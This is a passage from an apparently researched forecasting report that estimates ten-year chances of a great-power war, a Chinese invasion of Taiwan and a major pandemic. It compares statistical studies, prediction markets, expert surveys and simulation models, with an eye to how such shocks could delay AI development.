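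Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. The world's population has grown so fast that dividing by it almost always produces a decline. Spagat and van Weezel reply that deaths per head are the right measure of a random person's risk of dying in a war. They accept that this risk can fall while the distribution of raw deaths stays the same.

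Raw deaths are a better guide than deaths per head for forecasting disruption. In a world of eight billion people, a war would need more than 60 million battle deaths to match the Second World War per head, but a far smaller war could shut down chip production for a year.

Spagat and van Weezel's second argument does not depend on population. Clauset keeps the constant-risk model until the evidence against it reaches the 5% significance level. But if another peaceful century would be strong evidence against the model, the peaceful decades so far must already be some evidence against it. They add that the record would also fit a model in which wars with more than five million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945. A forecaster cannot use Clauset's test to choose between the two models.

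### Wars missing from the record

The Correlates of War data also make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel trace this to the rule that a state counted before 1920 only if Britain and France recognised it diplomatically. As a result, the data include no wars between states in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913, and none involving China until 1884.

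Spagat and colleagues used Project Mars, a newer dataset of 252 conventional wars, fought directly between organised armies, from 1800 to 2011. Up to 1950, wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but 49 did, and the probability of so few is below 0.01%. For wars above the median size of about 4,200 deaths, the pre-1950 rate implies about 40, but there were 28, and the probability of so few is about 3%.

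They found no clear change in raw numbers for the largest quarter of wars, but their test is weak for wars that large. Even for wars above the median size, it would miss a 30% fall in the rate more than half the time. The missing wars were mostly colonial or civil wars, so adding them barely changes the counts of great-power wars.

Battle deaths are an imperfect measure in any dataset. The Correlates of War figure for the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s is at least double the true number, which makes the recent period look deadlier than it was. Better military medicine has the opposite effect. Many soldiers now survive wounds that would once have killed them, so fighting of the same intensity produces fewer deaths.

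| Study | Wars counted | Measure of deaths | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 95 interstate | Raw | No detectable change |
| Nygård and colleagues | 95 interstate | Raw | Smaller wars, most likely from 1950 |
| Fagan and colleagues | Interstate, civil and colonial | Raw | Breaks just before the First World War and just after the Second |
| Spagat and van Weezel | 574 interstate and civil | Per head | Decline if the line is 1950, unclear if it is 1945 |
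| van Weezel | 570 interstate and civil | Both | Decline likely per head, not in raw deaths |
| Spagat and colleagues | 252 conventional | Both | Fewer wars after 1950, unclear for the largest in raw deaths |

The evidence for change over time is strongest for the number of wars and their typical size, and weakest for wars as large as the two world wars, which matter most to a forecaster.

### How wars start and how they grow

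A great-power war requires both a clash and a failure to contain it, and the two risks could have changed independently. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller studied them separately in *Only the Dead* (2019).

To measure how readily states start fighting, Braumoeller counted the occasions each year on which two states used force against each other. He divided that by the number of pairs that could plausibly fight, giving more weight to neighbours and to pairs that included a major power. Requiring both sides to use force leaves out trivial skirmishes. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 except the world wars. The rate fell around the end of the Cold War, to about the level of the late nineteenth century. Because Braumoeller used the Correlates of War data, his nineteenth-century rate is largely European. Even so, his result is hard to reconcile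 with the idea that states in general became less willing to use force after 1945. If great powers stopped fighting each other, the reason is more likely specific to them.

Braumoeller found no trend in how deadly wars become once they start. He put the chance that a new war reaches the First World War's toll of about ten million battle deaths at roughly 1 in 100. With a new war every two years, that implies a chance of about 5% a decade, close to the figure from Clauset's model.

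Both calculations draw the number of soldiers killed in every new war from the same distribution. This implies that a war between two small states is as likely to kill ten million soldiers as one between China and India, which cannot be literally true. The 2025 study by Clauset, Walter and two other researchers models each war year by year instead of using a single draw, but it still doesn't account for who is fighting.

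Clauset and colleagues used yearly estimates of battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. For each war, they divided each year's deaths by the previous year's. Increases and decreases by the same factor were about equally common, so deaths were about as likely to halve as to double. Each further year of war carried about a 10% risk that deaths would double and a 1% risk that they would rise tenfold or more.

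Very large civil wars tended to become less intense the following year, but large wars between states showed no such tendency. Clauset and colleagues suggest this is because states can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies, while rebels soon run short of people and money. When they simulated wars between states without escalation, they got too few large ones. Adding escalation brought the simulated sizes close to those of real wars over the past two centuries.

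The result for wars between states is based on only 97 yearly ratios from 18 conflicts. To match the historical sizes of these wars, the team borrowed the pattern of escalation from civil wars, multiplied first-year deaths by 20 and let the fighting escalate twice a year. Other adjustments also worked, so the good fit does not show that the world wars grew this way. Still, the study gives a reason not to judge a war by its opening months. A clash between great powers that begins with a few thousand deaths could become a very large war, and nothing in the record since 1946 suggests that such wars reliably de-escalate on their own.

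### Weighing constant risk against a durable peace

A forecaster can give each view a weight and adjust the weights based on how long the peace has lasted. Suppose that under constant risk a great-power war has a 2% chance of starting each year, which is about the rate of Levy's general wars since 1495. Suppose also that under the rival view, a durable peace began after 1945 and cut the yearly chance by 80%, to 0.4%.

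Suppose also that, before considering how long the peace has lasted, the forecaster puts 65% on constant risk and 35% on the alternative, because the world still consists of rival states with no government above them. The table shows the calculation for the 77 years of peace from 1945 to 2022 and the 77 years from then to 2100.

| | Constant risk | Durable peace |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of war | 2% | 0.4% |
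| Starting weight | 65% | 35% |
| Chance of 77 years without a war | 21% | 73% |
| Weight after 77 years of peace | 35% | 65% |
| Chance of a war in the next 77 years | 79% | 27% |
| Chance of a war in the next ten years | 18% | 4% |

The new weights come from the same Bayesian updating as the earlier estimates for world wars. Updating on the long peace happens to reverse the odds exactly. Averaging the last two rows with these weights gives a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2100 and a 9% chance in the next ten years.

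Converting the 45% into a ten-year figure with the Poisson formula would give 7.5%, which is too low for the coming decade because the formula spreads the risk evenly over the century. In the weighted calculation, the risk is highest at the start, because each further decade of peace would make the durable view more credible and lower the estimate for the next.

Starting the period after the Korean War instead of in 1945, or extending it to 2026, leaves the estimate at 9%. The assumptions matter more. A prior of 80% on constant risk would give 12% a decade, and a prior of 40% would give 6%. If the durable peace cut the risk by only half, the original weights would give 14%. Using the Correlates of War rate of ten great-power wars in 211 years, with the same 80% cut in risk, gives about 12%.

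The starting weights are the hardest part of the calculation to justify. They should reflect everything the forecaster knows about the causes of war except how long the peace has lasted. But scholars developed many of the arguments for a durable peace to explain why no very large war had occurred. A forecaster who finds those arguments persuasive because they explain the peace, and then updates on the 77 years without such a war, counts the same evidence twice.

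### Nuclear weapons and trade

The durable-peace view depends on how well it explains why the risk fell. The best candidate is nuclear deterrence, the fear that a war between two nuclear states would destroy both. In *What Causes War?*, the political scientist Greg Cashman reports wide agreement among scholars that nuclear weapons on both sides greatly reduce the chance of war, though they do not prevent crises and smaller clashes. Deterrence does not rule out war entirely, since India and Pakistan fought a small one in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons.

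Deterrence fits the pattern in the data fairly well. It would affect great powers far more than other states, which could explain why the great powers avoided war with each other during the Cold War while armed clashes in general remained common. The timing fits too. Historians cited by Spagat and colleagues describe the Korean War as the point at which the United States and the Soviet Union learned to manage their rivalry. Before it, many American policymakers thought they could win a nuclear war, and few had given serious thought to fighting a limited one. However, Spagat and colleagues already had the 1950 date from the statistical studies when they turned to the historians, and a search for turning points near another date might also have succeeded.

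Nuclear weapons could also make great-power war both rarer and much worse. We can't tell from the battle-death record, because it contains no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. If they do have this effect, war would be less likely to delay AI progress, but any delay it caused could last for decades.

Trade is a weaker explanation. Oneal, Russett and Berbaum (2003) estimated in *Causes of Peace* that moving a pair of countries from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic dependence on each other cuts the risk of a deadly dispute by 32%. They estimated a 27% reduction from the growth in trade between the United States and China. Countries that trade heavily also tend to be richer and to belong to the same international organisations, so the effect of trade is hard to isolate. World trade was also at a record high just before the First World War.

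Even at face value, a 27% cut would lower a yearly risk of 2% to about 1.5%, and the ten-year chance from 18% to 14%. The spread of democracy cannot explain the rest of the 80% reduction in the durable-peace calculation, since neither the Soviet Union nor China was a democracy. Most of that reduction would therefore have to come from nuclear deterrence. Its effect on great powers is very hard to measure, because they have had nuclear weapons only since 1945, and almost all of that time falls within the peace that deterrence is supposed to explain.

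## Forecasts of a war over Taiwan

The dispute over Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and the United States arms, is the one most likely to test deterrence between nuclear-armed great powers. It also matters most for AI, because the island makes most of the world's advanced chips. McGuire and Ottinger, in *Formosa*, put its share at about 70% and call chip production arguably the key bottleneck to building larger computers for training AI. An attack could draw the United States and China into a war with each other, and it could cut off the supply of chips even if it didn't.

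China has not tried to invade Taiwan's main island since 1949, when the losing side in the civil war retreated there. Under the Jeffreys prior, 77 years without an invasion give a chance of about 6% a decade. But for most of that time China could not have landed a large army across the strait, and it is now acquiring "increasingly credible means" of taking Taiwan by force, according to von Sydow (2024) in *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* The lack of an invasion so far is therefore weak evidence about the next ten years, and most published estimates rest on people's judgement instead.

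### Invasion, blockade and control

The site Metaculus pools the forecasts of volunteers. One user, casens (2022), asked for the chance of an invasion before each of several dates in *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* On Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 13 cents suggests a 13% chance. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* and Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026) recorded Polymarket's prices.

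The last column of the table converts the forecasts to yearly rates so that they can be compared. Solving the Poisson formula for the yearly rate gives −ln(1 − P) divided by the number of years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, a 10% chance over 2.1 years is a rate of 5% a year.

| Forecast | Date | Event | Deadline | Forecasters | Chance | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
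| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Full-scale invasion | Before 2028 | 886 | 10% | 5% |
| Metaculus, quoted by McGuire and Ottinger | 2025 | Full-scale invasion | Within ten years | About 800 | 37% | 5% |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | China controls at least half of Taiwan | Before 2030 | – | 13% | 3% |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | 90 | 40% | 12% |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Full-scale blockade | Before 2035 | 90 | 70% | 13% |
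| Polymarket, from Project Muninn | Apr 2026 | Offensive to take any inhabited territory | End of 2026 | Traders | 9% | 13% |
| Polymarket, from Orrery | Jul 2026 | Offensive to take any inhabited territory | End of 2027 | Traders | 13% | 10% |

Differences in question wording explain most of the spread between forecasts. On the same site in the same week, the forecast yearly rate for a blockade was almost four times the rate for Chinese control of half the island, with the rate for an invasion in between. That order makes sense because a blockade is the easiest of the three to start and control requires China to win.

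The sizes of the two probabilities fit together less well. At 5% a year, the chance of an invasion before 2030 is about 19%. If China could gain control only by invading, a 13% chance of control would imply that about two in three invasions succeed before the deadline. Yet ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, reports that Chinese officials recognise that a landing would carry "a high risk of failure". Some forecasters may expect China to gain control through a blockade that forces a surrender. It is also likely that different people answered the two questions and nobody compared the answers.

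The time horizon affects these forecasts less than the wording of the question does. In the first half of 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion a 20% chance before 2028, 30% before 2030 and 41% before 2035. Those figures imply a rate of about 8% a year up to 2028, 7% for the next two years and 3% after that. The forecasters evidently thought the late 2020s were more dangerous than the early 2030s. Extending the rate up to 2028 over a full decade would give 56%, well above their 41% forecast for 2035.

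The date of a forecast matters about as much as its horizon. On casens's question, the forecast probability of an invasion before 2028 fell from 20% to 12% by October 2025, and to 10% a few weeks later. The passage of time alone should have lowered it to about 16%, so the other six points reflect forecasters changing their minds in well under a year.

### Why the market prices run high

Polymarket's rates are at least double the Metaculus rate for an invasion, again partly because the questions are worded differently. The Polymarket contract pays out if China starts an offensive to take any inhabited island that Taiwan governs, including Kinmen, which is about three kilometres from a new Chinese airport. According to a comment on Manifold, another forecasting site, the Metaculus question requires at least 1,000 Chinese troops on the main island, so seizing Kinmen alone would not count.

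The "Yes" price is also pushed up because traders' money is locked up until the contract settles. In late July 2026, a trader who was certain that China would not attack could pay 87 cents for a "No" contract and collect $1 after 17 months. If traders want to earn 5% a year on locked-up money, they will pay at most 93 cents for that contract, so the "Yes" price would stay near 7 cents even if everyone thought an invasion impossible. Under the same assumption, the actual "Yes" price of 13 cents corresponds to a probability of about 7%, or 5% a year. The close match with Metaculus is partly luck, and the correction would be smaller if the platform paid interest on the contracts.

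The prices of the shortest contracts look the least believable. On 11 April 2026, traders put the chance of an invasion by the end of June at 4%, equivalent to a rate of 19% a year. By 28 April the price had halved to 2%, according to Improve the News' *Will There Be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*, although the remaining time had shrunk by only a fifth.

A small amount of money can move such a price. Value The Markets calculated in *Analyzing China's Recent Airspace Reservation and Its Implications for Taiwan* that $9,148 would shift the June contract by five percentage points, and took this as a sign that the market was robust. The contract cost 2.6 cents at the time, so that sum would have nearly tripled its price. The contract for the end of 2026 is much bigger. Accrue's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* lists $23.4 million in past trades, though less than $1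 million was on offer to buyers and sellers at the time.

### What the expert surveys measure

Surveys of specialists produce the most alarming numbers. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries in late 2025 for its *Global Foresight 2036*. Seventy per cent thought China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that, according to TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036*. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) reports that 40% of the same respondents expected another world war.

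Neither figure is a probability. The 70% is the share of people who agreed with a statement, and they could agree whether they put the chance at 55% or 95%. If those who agreed would say 60% on average and everyone else 20%, the average estimate would be 48%, or between 6% and 7% a year. Reading the 70% as a probability would give 12% a year. In the first survey of the series, the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2033*, 70% also agreed, but only 12% agreed strongly.

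The Council on Foreign Relations got an even higher figure by asking about something vaguer. Its experts put the chance of a "cross-strait crisis" with a high impact on US interests in 2026 at 50% or more. They rated 28 of the 30 scenarios at least that likely, which suggests that they were rating how worried they felt. The Stimson Center's *Top Ten Global Risks* left Taiwan out of its main risks for 2026. Von Sydow had already noticed the pattern in forecasts from 2013 to 2023, in which many experts expected China to use some kind of force within ten years, while forecasters still rated the overall risk of war as low.

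### What US officials said in 2026

For several years, the American debate focused on 2027, the year by which Xi Jinping, China's leader, had reportedly told his military to be ready to take Taiwan. Late in 2025, the Pentagon still believed that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for the island by then, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The official assessments of 2026 rest on the difference between being ready to invade and deciding to do so.

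In March, ODNI judged that Beijing had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. China does, however, insist on unification by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report of 1 October carried by The Straits Times, cited US officials who said that an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. They added that the risk could rise from 2028 if Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which stresses the island's separate identity, won that year's election.

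The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the March assessment understates China's strategy for Taiwan.

### Reasons for expecting peace or war

The best reason to expect no war over Taiwan in the next few years is that China's high command is depleted. Investigations and expulsions have left the Central Military Commission, which would have to order and run an invasion, with two active members out of seven, including Xi. Urmas Hõbepappel, writing for the Estonian think tank ICDS, adds that the military has not yet adopted the joint training it would need for a landing or a blockade. New commanders would need several years to introduce it. A US official told Reuters that an invasion would probably be the hardest military operation since the Allied landings in Normandy.

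Hõbepappel also considers a less comforting interpretation of the purge. Zhang Youxia, the top general whom the party accused in January 2026, reportedly preferred a deadline of 2035 to one of 2027, so Xi may have removed the person most likely to tell him that an attack would fail. China has also sometimes gone to war before it was ready. Mao Zedong sent lightly armed troops against American forces in Korea months after the civil war, and fought India in 1962 just after a catastrophic famine. But Mao saw an immediate threat in both cases, and Hõbepappel thinks Xi would probably hold back unless Taiwan crossed one of Beijing's red lines, for instance by declaring independence.

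Taiwan's politics looked calmer in the spring than they do now. In Hõbepappel's hopeful scenario, the opposition Kuomintang, which favours closer ties with the mainland, wins in 2028 and gives Xi a reason to wait. But in the local elections of 28 November, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won 10 of the 22 top posts, twice as many as in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, concludes that a DPP victory in 2028 has become more likely. US officials associate that outcome with a higher risk.

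Investment on the Chinese side of the strait is a weaker argument for peace. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, points to the airports, railways and industrial parks being built in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, and doubts that a government expecting war would build them there. This is some evidence about the risk of war in 2027, but much weaker evidence about the risk in 2034. China has also been building landing barges and stockpiling minerals, which McGuire and Ottinger see as signs that it is preparing for a war and the sanctions that would follow.

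American readiness could matter as much as Chinese readiness. The forecasting team Sentinel reported in its *Global Risks Weekly Roundup #14/2025* (April 2025) that some Pentagon planners were concerned about readiness for a Taiwan war because the United States had fired so many precision munitions at the Houthis in Yemen.

### From an invasion to a war between great powers

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would become a great-power war only if the United States or another great power fought China over it. The chance of a US-China war starting this way is the chance of an invasion multiplied by the chance that the United States would fight if China invaded.

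The Metaculus rates from early 2025 give a 37% chance of an invasion in the ten years from December 2026. If we accept what the US officials said and remove all the risk before 2028, the chance falls to 31%. The drop is only six percentage points because most of the risk was in the later years. The good news of 2026 would matter more to someone who expects the decisive period of AI development to be over by 2028.

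For the second number, Metaculus forecasters gave a 62% chance that the United States would intervene. McGuire and Ottinger use 50%, because they find the Trump administration much less willing to fight for other countries than its predecessors. They don't go lower because China would have good reason to strike American forces first, which might leave Washington with little choice. But China is more likely to attack when it expects the United States to stay out, so intervention should be less likely in the cases where China does invade than in general. On balance, 50% seems reasonable, but there is no record of similar cases to check it against.

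Multiplying 31% by 50% gives a 15% chance of a US-China war over ten years.

| Assumptions | Invasion in ten years | United States fights | US-China war |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire's personal estimates | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Metaculus rates without the risk before 2028 | 31% | 50% | 15% |
| Metaculus on both steps | 37% | 62% | 23% |

The calculation leaves out wars that begin with a blockade. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a blockade before 2035 at 70% and the chance of an invasion at 41%, so they must have thought a blockade without an invasion was fairly likely. If the chance of that were about 30%, and one such blockade in ten led to fighting between the United States and China, the middle estimate would rise from 15% to 18%.

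McGuire and Ottinger also estimate a 5% chance that a US-China war would turn nuclear. They think each side would try to keep the fighting away from its own territory, and they point to several wars in which nuclear powers accepted humiliation without using nuclear weapons. Most of their 5% comes from accidents. For example, an American strike on anti-ship missiles might also destroy nuclear ones, and China might take the strike for an attempt to disarm it. Their chain of estimates gives a 0.9% chance of nuclear war. That figure uses the 37% chance of an invasion from Metaculus, but McGuire's own estimate of 25% would give 0.6%.

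A conflict over Taiwan could harm AI development without becoming a great-power war. According to ODNI, it would disrupt technology supply chains and frighten investors even if the United States stayed out. For forecasting the supply of computing power, the 31% chance of an invasion is therefore more relevant than the 15% chance of a great-power war. A long blockade might do as much harm as an invasion. A blockade that ended after a month probably would not delay AI by a year, but the Metaculus question does not distinguish between long and short blockades.

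### Forecasts against the historical record

The 15% estimate is high by historical standards. Excluding the world wars, pairs of major powers have gone to war at a rate of about 5% per decade. The earlier calculation that weighed constant risk against a durable peace gave a 9% chance of any great-power war in the next ten years. A war between two particular great powers cannot be more likely than a war between any great powers, so the 9% and 15% estimates are inconsistent.

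Either the historical rate or the forecasts could need revising. The historical rate averages over pairs of countries such as Britain and the United States, which have no territory to fight over, and it doesn't account for landing barges or elections in Taipei. Forecasters know about these but may give them too much weight. A 15% risk over Taiwan is easily compatible with the long-run rate of 38% a decade for great-power wars of any size, but relying on that rate means setting aside most of the evidence that the risk of great-power war fell after 1945.

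Too little time has passed to judge the forecasts by their results. China has not invaded Taiwan since the Metaculus question opened in May 2022. The chance of no invasion over that period was 80% if the annual risk was 5%, and 91% if it was 2%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a 53% probability.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts over about two decades and found that their accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. Most of the invasion forecasts that matter for a ten-year window are for dates beyond that point.

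In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100. According to results quoted by McGuire and Ottinger, the experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters gave 9%. The estimates were 8% and 4% for nuclear war alone, and 12% and 2% for AI. Nobody can score these forecasts for decades, so they are more evidence of disagreement than of accuracy. Still, a twofold gap between two well-informed groups is a fair indication of how much error to allow for in the Taiwan figures.

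Base rates should get more weight in longer-range forecasts. Averaging the 15% from the chain and the 5% from the record of major-power pairs gives a 10% chance of a US-China war over the next ten years, though anything from 5% to 23% is defensible. That would put the chance of any great-power war somewhat above the earlier 9%, since Russia and NATO could also fight. The 10% should not be added to the 9%, because some of the wars used to estimate the 9% arose from disputes like the one over Taiwan.

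## Four centuries of epidemics and the chance of another pandemic

Historians have recorded far more epidemics than great-power wars, but the largest epidemics are about as rare as world wars. Published estimates of the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 in the next ten years run from about 2% to more than 30%. Much of the gap arises because forecasters define "like COVID-19" differently.

### From 395 epidemics to a yearly risk

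*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, including plague, smallpox, cholera, typhus and influenza. It counts overlapping outbreaks of the same disease as one epidemic. The team found death tolls for 182 epidemics. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and the team knew only the dates of the other 105.

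"Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics" ranks epidemics by intensity, which is deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's length in years. The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed about 32 million people, or 5.7 per thousand per year. The same intensity today would mean about 47 million deaths a year. COVID-19 caused 3.5 million reported deaths in its first 72 weeks, or 0.33 per thousand per year. Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population, but the adjustment suits epidemics better, because a larger population gives a virus more people to infect.

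The team then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve that turns into a power law at high values. They fitted it to epidemics with an intensity above 0.001 per thousand per year, equivalent to about 8,000 deaths a year today. Of the 395 epidemics, 151 were above that level. The share of these that reach an intensity of at least x is

S(x) = (1 + 1.40 × (x − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40)

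The formula gives about 7% for the intensity of COVID-19 and 0.9% for that of the 1918 flu. In the tail, epidemics ten times as intense are about 19% as common. The figure for wars in Clauset's model was 30%, so extreme sizes are somewhat rarer among epidemics.

The yearly risk is the share multiplied by the number of such epidemics per year. Marani and colleagues assume that the shape of the curve stays the same but let the yearly number of epidemics vary, because that number rose and fell ninefold over the record. To estimate the present risk, they use the number from 2000 to 2019.

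The researchers left epidemics after 1945 out of the curve because vaccines and effective treatments cut many of them short, and they wanted to know how deadly diseases are without them. William Pan, a co-author, said in Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* that they chose 1945 because it marked the start of the antibiotic era, and 1600 because public records of deaths became more common around then. They also excluded HIV, malaria and COVID-19, which are still spreading.

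### The 38% and the 2%

Two often-quoted figures from this study seem to contradict each other. The study's summary gives a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in one's lifetime, which over an 80-year life is about 0.6% a year, or 6% a decade. The Duke University press release, Penn's *Statistics say large pandemics are more likely than we thought*, gives about 2% a year, or 18% a decade.

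The 38% and 2% figures describe different events. The 38% is the chance, over a lifetime of 100 years, of a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 would have been without lockdowns, contact tracing and quarantine. Marani and colleagues assumed that COVID-19 would then have killed eight times as many people, and they estimated one pandemic of that intensity every 209 years. That is a chance of about 0.5% a year, or 5% over ten years. The 2% is the yearly chance of a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 actually was, rounded from their estimate of one in 59.

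Penn combined the two, writing that someone born in 2000 would have had a 38% chance of experiencing a COVID-like pandemic by 2021. At 2% a year the chance would have been 35%, so close to 38% that the mistake is easy to miss.

Both figures are also out of date. The journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and the team's data page, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), now has corrected code. The lifetime chance fell from 38% to 17%, although the summary of the corrected paper still gives 38%. The table shows the average time between events before and after the correction, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures.

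| Pandemic at least as intense as | Original | Corrected | Chance per decade | If outbreaks triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as it happened | 59 years | 129 years (120–140) | 7.5% | 21% |
| COVID-19 without interventions | 209 years | 523 years (450–622) | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| The 1918 influenza | 400 years | 877 years (730–1,081) | 1.1% | 3.4% |

The study's ten-year probability is 7.5% for a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 was and 1.9% for one as intense as COVID-19 could have been, so it now supports neither 6% nor 18%.

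Even the 7.5% is probably too high, because it uses reported deaths. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues) estimates that COVID-19 directly caused 11 to 12 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, about twice the reported number. Using that toll in the fitted curve lowers the chance to between 4% and 5% a decade.

The intervals are too narrow. They account for errors of up to 50% in each historical death toll, but not for the uncertainty from having so few extreme epidemics. In the 427 years since 1600, no other epidemic has matched the intensity of the 1918 pandemic. With the Jeffreys prior, one such event in that period gives a 3.4% chance per decade of another, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 9%.

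Using 2000–2019 to represent the present also lowers the estimates. After the correction, the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the one in 1918 ranges from 0.11% to 0.89% over the four centuries, and today's figure is at the bottom of that range. A standard model with a constant rate gives one such epidemic every 235 years, or a 4.2% chance per decade, almost four times the team's own figure.

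The threefold rise is a scenario that Marani and colleagues based on separate research showing that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000. They think it could happen over decades. Even after such a rise, the yearly risk of a pandemic like that of 1918 would be 0.34%, below the 0.55% they estimate for the time when it struck.

### Counting pandemics since 1890

A forecaster can also count past pandemics instead of fitting a curve. Such counts often begin with the influenza pandemic of 1889–90, which killed about a million people and spread around the world in about four months, according to *Revisiting Pearl’s influenza studies by bootstrapping for forward variable selection*. The count here begins in 1890 but excludes that pandemic, to avoid starting with an event.

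Sharma's *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, the World Bank volume containing the chapter by Madhav and colleagues, lists death tolls for the later epidemics. Influenza killed 20 to 100 million people in 1918–20, 0.7 to 1.5 million in 1957–58, about a million in 1968–70, and 152,000 to 576,000 in 2009–10. COVID-19 had caused 6.5 million reported deaths by the end of 2022.

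That makes five pandemics in 137 years that each killed at least 100,000 people, or a 31% chance per decade. Four of them killed roughly a million people or more, which gives a 25% chance. Two killed at least five million, which gives 14%, and only the 1918 pandemic killed 1% of the world's population, which gives 7%. Adding back the 1889 pandemic would raise the first two figures to 35% and 30%.

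The count covers only influenza and coronaviruses. HIV has killed more than 40 million people, and a plague pandemic that reached India in the 1890s killed more than ten million. Including both would raise the estimated chance of a pandemic with at least five million deaths from 14% to 25%. But they killed over decades, and neither halted the world economy within weeks, so they are poor examples of the kind of shock that concerns an AI forecaster.

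### A hundred thousand simulated years

Madhav and colleagues simulate pandemics because they think the historical record is too short to show how bad they can get. Their 2025 World Bank chapter gives the most recent detailed estimate: a 50% chance within 25 years of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19, or 24% a decade at a constant rate. UCSF's *The Next Time* (2026), an announcement of a University of California event in May 2026, still presents the 25-year figure as new.

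Each simulated pandemic starts with one infected person, in a place chosen using maps of animal hosts and past outbreaks. The model then simulates the spread of the disease day by day as people commute, fly, fall ill, recover or die. It also includes government responses and, in some runs, a vaccine. The team simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year and counted how many reached each death threshold. For example, 4.2% of the simulated years had pandemics that killed at least 10 million people, which gives a 35% chance of at least one such pandemic over ten years.

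The model uses the historical record mainly to set how often outbreaks start. In the model, influenza pandemics occur about 30 years apart on average. Outbreaks of SARS-like coronaviruses begin about once every nine years, though most stay small.

The results depend heavily on whether one counts reported deaths or all deaths. The chapter puts the chance of an event with COVID-19's reported toll at 2–3% a year, or 18–26% over a decade. In the simulation that also counts unreported deaths, a toll of 11 to 12 million has a chance of about 4% a year, or roughly one in three over a decade. The gap is wider for a pandemic on the scale of 1918. An annex in Sharma's volume scales the 1918 toll to today's population, getting at least 87 million deaths, and puts the chance of such a pandemic below 1% per decade based on reported deaths. Counting all deaths, the chapter puts the chance of a pandemic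 that kills more than 80 million people at about 8% per decade. The 8% is the fairer comparison because historians' figures for 1918 are estimates of all deaths.

The simulation produces more large pandemics than have actually occurred. At its rate of 4.2% a year, we would expect almost six pandemics with at least 10 million deaths in 137 years. There were two, even after scaling past death tolls to today's population. The chance of two or fewer at that rate is about 7%. Madhav and colleagues could reply that pandemics have become more likely because people travel more and have more contact with wild animals.

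The results are probably too high because the model assumes that public health measures reduce the spread of influenza by only 3–10%, and influenza causes almost two-thirds of the simulated deaths. In 2020, the measures against COVID-19 almost eliminated seasonal influenza in many countries, so governments could probably reduce the spread of a severe strain by more than the model assumes. Ginkgo Biosecurity, the company behind the simulations, keeps much of the code and data private, so outsiders cannot easily test how much this assumption affects the results.

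Madhav and colleagues, however, call their estimates a lower bound because the estimates exclude laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks, bacteria, diseases carried by insects and undiscovered viruses.

### Ten-year probabilities compared

The table's range for the counts is again the middle 90% under the Jeffreys prior. The range for Marani and colleagues comes from their own intervals. The range for the simulation shows the results if the yearly risk falls by 2% a year or rises by 5% a year.

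| Method | Pandemic | Chance in ten years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count since 1890 | At least 100,000 deaths | 31% | 15–51% |
| Count since 1890 | At least 1 million deaths | 25% | 11–46% |
| Count since 1890 | At least 5 million deaths | 14% | 4–33% |
| Count since 1890 | At least 1% of the world's population | 7% | 1–25% |
| Marani and colleagues, corrected | COVID-19's intensity | 7.5% | 6.9–8.0% |
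| Marani and colleagues, corrected | COVID-19's intensity without interventions | 1.9% | 1.6–2.2% |
| Marani and colleagues, corrected | 1918's intensity | 1.1% | 0.9–1.4% |
| Madhav and colleagues | At least 1 million deaths | 48% | 45–56% |
| Madhav and colleagues | At least 10 million deaths | 35% | 32–42% |
| Madhav and colleagues | At least 25 million deaths | 23% | 21–28% |
| Madhav and colleagues | At least 100 million deaths | 5.8% | 5.5–7.5% |
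| Madhav and colleagues | COVID-19's reported toll | 18–26% | – |

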